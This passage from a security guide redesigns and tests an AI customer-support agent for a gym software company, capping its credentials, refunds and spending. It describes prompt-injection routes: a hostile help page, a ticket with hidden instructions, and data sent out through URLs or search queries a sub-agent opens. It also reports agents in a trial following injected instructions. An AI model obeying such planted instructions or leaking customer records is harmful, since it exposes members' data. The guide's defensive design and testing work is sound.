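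A company can avoid these problems by measuring each surface in its own unit and setting a separate threshold for each. The gym company might accept a loss of up to $5,000 a day and a leak of one gym's data per ticket. An agent that exceeds either threshold needs a redesign, even if it stays well within the other. Many useful agents would get a 5 on some surface, so a company can't rank them by their worst score alone. It can compare them using the units, because "400 gyms" and "two gyms" are clearly different even if both earn a 5.

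### The redesign

The company makes four changes. The agent gets a credential for only the gym that sent the ticket. The payment service caps the agent's total refunds at $1,000 a day. Each ticket has a hard cap of $1 on model usage, shared by the agent and its sub-agents. The sub-agents keep only their web tool and can no longer delegate.

| Tool | Credential | Greatest effect | Reversible? | Limit | Enforcer | Owner |
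|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets (**A**) | Helpdesk key | A stranger's text steers the agent | No | 2,000 tickets a day; the rest go to staff | Helpdesk software | Support manager |
| Query customer records (**B**) | A key for one gym, which expires with the ticket | Discloses that gym's records | No | 1 gym per ticket | Database | Database administrator |
| Refund a payment | Payment key | Pays out $1,000 a day | Rarely | $200 per refund; $1,000 per day | Payment service | Finance manager |
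| Send email (**C**) | Company mail account | Sends one gym's records to anyone | No | None | Nobody | Support manager |
| Start sub-agents | None passed on | Three web searches that mislead the agent | An operator can stop them | Depth 1, fan-out 3 | Agent software | Engineering manager |
| Browse the web, through sub-agents (**A**, **C**) | None | Returns hostile text; sends out whatever the agent put in the request | No | Web tool only | Agent software | Engineering manager |
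| Use the model | Model provider's key | Costs $2,000 a day | No | $1 per ticket | Budget software | Engineering manager |

The same failures now have much smaller effects:

| Failure | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds for three hours | $36,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 tickets stuck for ten hours | $20,000 | $100 |
| Every ticket in a day uses as much as it can | No limit | $2,000 |
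| Gyms that one ticket can expose | 400 | 1 |
| Agents per ticket that can read records or pay refunds | At least 4 | 1 |

The $2,000 maximum depends on the limit of 2,000 tickets. Without that limit, an attacker could send 20,000 tickets and run up a $20,000 bill at $1 each. The budget software also has to reserve money before each call to prevent overspending.

The gym company needs a basis for its refund ceiling. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company, limits what its payroll agent can transfer. Before each run, Terminal 3 authorises a maximum equal to base salaries plus a margin, and writes it into the agent's credential. By the same method, if the gym company normally refunds about $800 a day, a 25% margin gives a daily ceiling of $1,000.

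### What risk remains

The first agent still has all three ingredients for a leak, because it reads web text returned by the sub-agents while it has access to a gym's records and can send email.

"One gym per ticket" is also not a daily limit. Suppose a popular help page contains an injection, and 200 tickets a day lead a sub-agent to that page. If those tickets come from random gyms, they involve about 158 different gyms:

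400 × (1 − (399/400)²⁰⁰) ≈ 158

If the injection worked every time, one page could expose well over a third of the gyms in a day, one ticket at a time. So the map should have a second entry, "up to 400 gyms per day", until the company adds a limit that stops the agent after the first few suspicious emails.

IMDA recommends that agents communicate through structured formats rather than free text. For example, the company could allow a sub-agent to return only a software version, a date, or "yes", "no" or "unknown". A hostile page could still cause a wrong answer, but the answer couldn't carry instructions to the main agent. The main agent would also lose the explanations that make many help pages useful.

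The sub-agents also remain a way to send data out. A compromised first agent could ask one to open a web address that contains a member's name and phone number. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant can open only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a similar safeguard, which stops agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already in public indexes. Neither safeguard would stop the agent from putting private details into a search query, so the software would need to restrict search queries as well.

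Email is harder to fix. If a person spent a minute checking each of the 2,000 daily replies, it would take more than 33 hours a day, which is work for over four full-time employees. The company could instead let the agent send replies without review only to the registered address of the person who sent the ticket, and have staff check the rest. If staff checked 5% of replies, that would take 100 minutes a day. But a gym member could still hide instructions in a ticket and receive other members' details at their own registered address. For members' tickets, the agent's credential should therefore give access only to that member's records, while gym staff may need access to the whole gym's.

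The credential limit works only if the company knows which gym a ticket belongs to. Someone can forge the sender of an ordinary email and claim to write for any of the 400 gyms. The agent should therefore have no access to records when it handles a ticket from someone who hasn't logged in.

Some program has to issue the single-gym credentials, and that program can open every gym's records. The agent can't use the program's authority, but an attacker who broke into the program could. The program needs its own row on the map and its own owner.

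Refund losses can also build up slowly, since a fault that reaches the $1,000 refund ceiling every day for a month costs $30,000, nearly as much as the original three-hour failure. The fault would be easier to notice if the payment service alerted the finance manager whenever refunds reached the ceiling. None of the limits prevents the agent from giving a customer wrong advice.

### What service the company loses

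Suppose a billing error charges 300 customers an extra $20 each. The refunds total $6,000, but the agent can pay only 50 of them before it reaches the daily ceiling, so staff have to handle the other 250. The finance manager could raise the ceiling for one day, which is safer than leaving it high all year.

The narrower credential also prevents some useful work. If 30 gyms report the same fault, the agent can't compare their records to find what they have in common. A separate tool could give it the number of similar reports without revealing which gyms sent them.

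At $5 an hour each, four agents reach the $1 cap in three minutes. If 3% of tickets need longer, staff receive 60 unfinished tickets a day. If each takes ten minutes of staff time at $30 an hour, that costs $300 a day. A $3 cap might leave only ten unfinished tickets, which would cost $50. But the higher cap would raise the cost of 100 stuck tickets from $100 to $300, and the daily maximum from $2,000 to $6,000. It would probably save money over a year, but the new maximum would exceed the company's $5,000 threshold. The company has to decide whether the threshold or the staff time matters more.

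The Frontier Model Forum accepts that restricting an agent can make it less useful and leaves deployers to weigh safety against usefulness. ASD's ACSC and its partners favour reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices mature. Restricting the shared credential is an easy choice under either view, because few tickets need another gym's records. The spending cap is a harder choice, because a stuck ticket wastes money but doesn't expose anyone's data.

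### How to test each limit

Testers should first bypass the model and use the agent's credential to request another gym's records directly from the database, which shows whether the access limit works. If they ask the agent instead and it declines, they learn how the model responded but not whether the database would have blocked the request.

| Limit | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gym per ticket | Use each gym's credential to request every other gym's records (400 × 399 requests) | 159,600 refusals |
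| $1,000 in refunds per day | After $800 of test refunds, send two requests for $200 at the same moment | The payment service pays exactly one |
| $1 per ticket | Give all four agents a task that never ends | All four stop, and the provider's bill for the ticket is no more than $1 |
| Web-only sub-agents | Call every other tool from a sub-agent, including the one that starts sub-agents | Every call fails |
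| 2,000 tickets per day | Submit 2,001 test tickets | The last one goes to staff |

These tests should run on copies of the real systems, with invented customers and payments. They should also cover what happens when an enforcer breaks. If the budget software goes offline, the agent should stop rather than carry on without a cap. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the system for approving them fails, and the same rule makes sense for budgets.

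The company then needs to test the complete agent, because data can leak through a route that nobody listed. IMDA describes such a test at City Developments Limited, a property company whose internal agent answers questions about the business. Testers from the consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas, such as property and finance. They logged in with restricted accounts and gradually moved towards forbidden subjects, for example by using a property account to ask about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those authorised accounts received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its instructions to see whether it would fill in the gaps.

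For the gym company, testers could log in as one gym and ask about another, then put instructions in tickets and on web pages the testers control. IMDA also reports a Singapore government trial with Google in which agents that operate a computer sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when hostile text contained instructions to do so. Adding a marked record for an invented customer to each gym's data would make leaks easier to spot, because no legitimate email should contain it.

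A failed attack is weaker evidence of safety than a refused database request, because the same attack might succeed with different wording. IMDA advises repeating tests because agents can behave differently with the same input. Even with repeated tests, it would be sensible to launch with ten gyms, which send about 50 tickets a day, and add others once the first weeks of logs contain nothing unexpected.

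### When to draw a new map

A map describes one configuration, and a small change can make an entry wrong.

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The helpdesk supplier adds a "merge accounts" action | Tool access, reversibility and the leak ingredients |
| Credential | An administrator widens a key during an outage and forgets to narrow it | The number of gyms within reach |
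| Model | The company switches to a model at a tenth of the price | Injection tests, and how many actions $1 now buys |
| Supplier | A new company provides the web search | Who receives the search queries, and whether the limits still apply |
| Sub-agent | A fourth sub-agent reads invoices | Depth, fan-out, and which agents combine private data with outside text |

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend evaluating agents with different tools, models and levels of access, and with other agents present or absent, which helps a company prepare for such changes. After a model change, the company needs to repeat the tests of the complete agent. The database test should give the same 159,600 refusals because it doesn't involve a model, but it takes little enough compute to run every night.

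IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as small edits to the prompt, and a full review for larger ones, such as a new model. A lighter review of prompt edits would have been risky with the first design, because the prompt contained two of its three limits and a small edit could have deleted either. In the redesign, software enforces every limit, so a lighter review is reasonable.

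Some entries become wrong even though nobody has changed the agent. If the company signs up another 200 gyms, the program that issues credentials can open 600 gyms' records instead of 400. The extra gyms would also add about 1,000 tickets a day. Under the old limit, all of those would go to staff, so someone might raise the limit to 3,000 without noticing that this also raises the maximum daily model cost to $3,000.
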